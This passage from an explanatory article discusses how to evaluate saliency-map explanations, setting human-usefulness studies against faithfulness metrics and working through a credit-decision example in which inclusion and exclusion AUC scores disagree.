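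The results were more favourable when Nguyen and colleagues considered only natural images and weighted them by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, a confidence threshold alone was 80.79% accurate at accepting or rejecting predictions. People who saw the model's confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw a map reached up to 88.77%. On dog breeds, the confidence threshold alone did better than people with or without maps.

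Nguyen and colleagues found that three metrics based on the object's location, including the pointing game, correlated poorly with participants' accuracy. They mention that deletion might not predict usefulness either, but they didn't test it.

A faithfulness score that correlates poorly with usefulness isn't necessarily wrong, because the two measure different things. If a classifier recognises dog breeds by faint textures across the whole image, a faithful map will mark pixels everywhere and most people will learn little from it. Conversely, the salient-object detector's maps might direct a person's attention to the animal and help them judge the label, but they contain no information about the classifier. Asking people to predict the classifier's answers on new images comes closer to testing faithfulness, but the result still depends on whether they can see the pattern in the maps and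 apply it.

### Can metrics disagree without being wrong?

Tomsett and colleagues treat disagreement between scores as evidence that the scores are unreliable, while Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement is often to be expected. They describe faithfulness as incompletely specified: everyone agrees that an explanation should accurately represent the model's behaviour, but this leaves open what the explanation means about that behaviour. A saliency map is only a list of numbers, which could mean that the prediction depends on the top regions, that the top regions are enough to support it, or that each value predicts how far the output will change. Testing the map's accuracy requires choosing one of these meanings.

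Many metrics have the same three parts: a set of altered inputs, a rule for judging the model's response to each, and a way of combining the results. AOPC and insertion, for example, differ in whether the altered inputs hide the top-ranked regions or show them. Retraining methods such as ROAR don't fit this scheme because they change the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other possible causes of disagreement between metrics. They argue that it doesn't come from rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because all the metrics they examined score an explanation using the model's outputs. They also argue that it doesn't come from different errors in measuring the same quantity, because the formulas define different quantities, which would still differ even if calculated perfectly.

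In one of their examples, a bank must tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. A short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the model's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the applicant's credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor.

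Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC give different answers for the same applicant. Suppose removing a factor means replacing it with the value of an approved applicant, and the output is the number of log-odds above that applicant's level:

| Order of factors | Inclusion AUC | Exclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use, late payments, inquiries, short history | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Late payments, inquiries, credit use, short history | 4.69 | 3.81 |

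The first order has the best possible Exclusion AUC, the second has the best possible Inclusion AUC, and both scores are correct. The first order is more useful to an applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most, and the second is more useful to an auditor who wants to know which factors raise the risk on their own.

This argument explains some of the disagreements in the experiments better than others. It fits conflicts between inclusion and exclusion in which the regions interact. It doesn't fully account for the reversed rankings that Tomsett and colleagues found, since an even background and a ceiling on the probability have little to do with what a map represents. Nor does it justify a good score for a random map. Blacking out scattered pixels may lower the output quickly, but few people use a saliency map to learn how the network reacts to scattered black pixels.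 Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether two fills correspond to different questions or one is a worse approximation to the same question.

They also point out that a reliable metric can still test the wrong claim, so checks like those of Tomsett and colleagues can't settle which metric to use. That choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. In American consumer lending, official guidance narrows the choice. It accepts comparing an applicant with those at or just above the passing score as one way to find the main reasons for a decision, which supports using such an applicant as the reference. Evaluators comparing image explainers rarely have a rule like this, so they have to state the claim they are testing and defend their choice of fill before seeing which explainer scores best.
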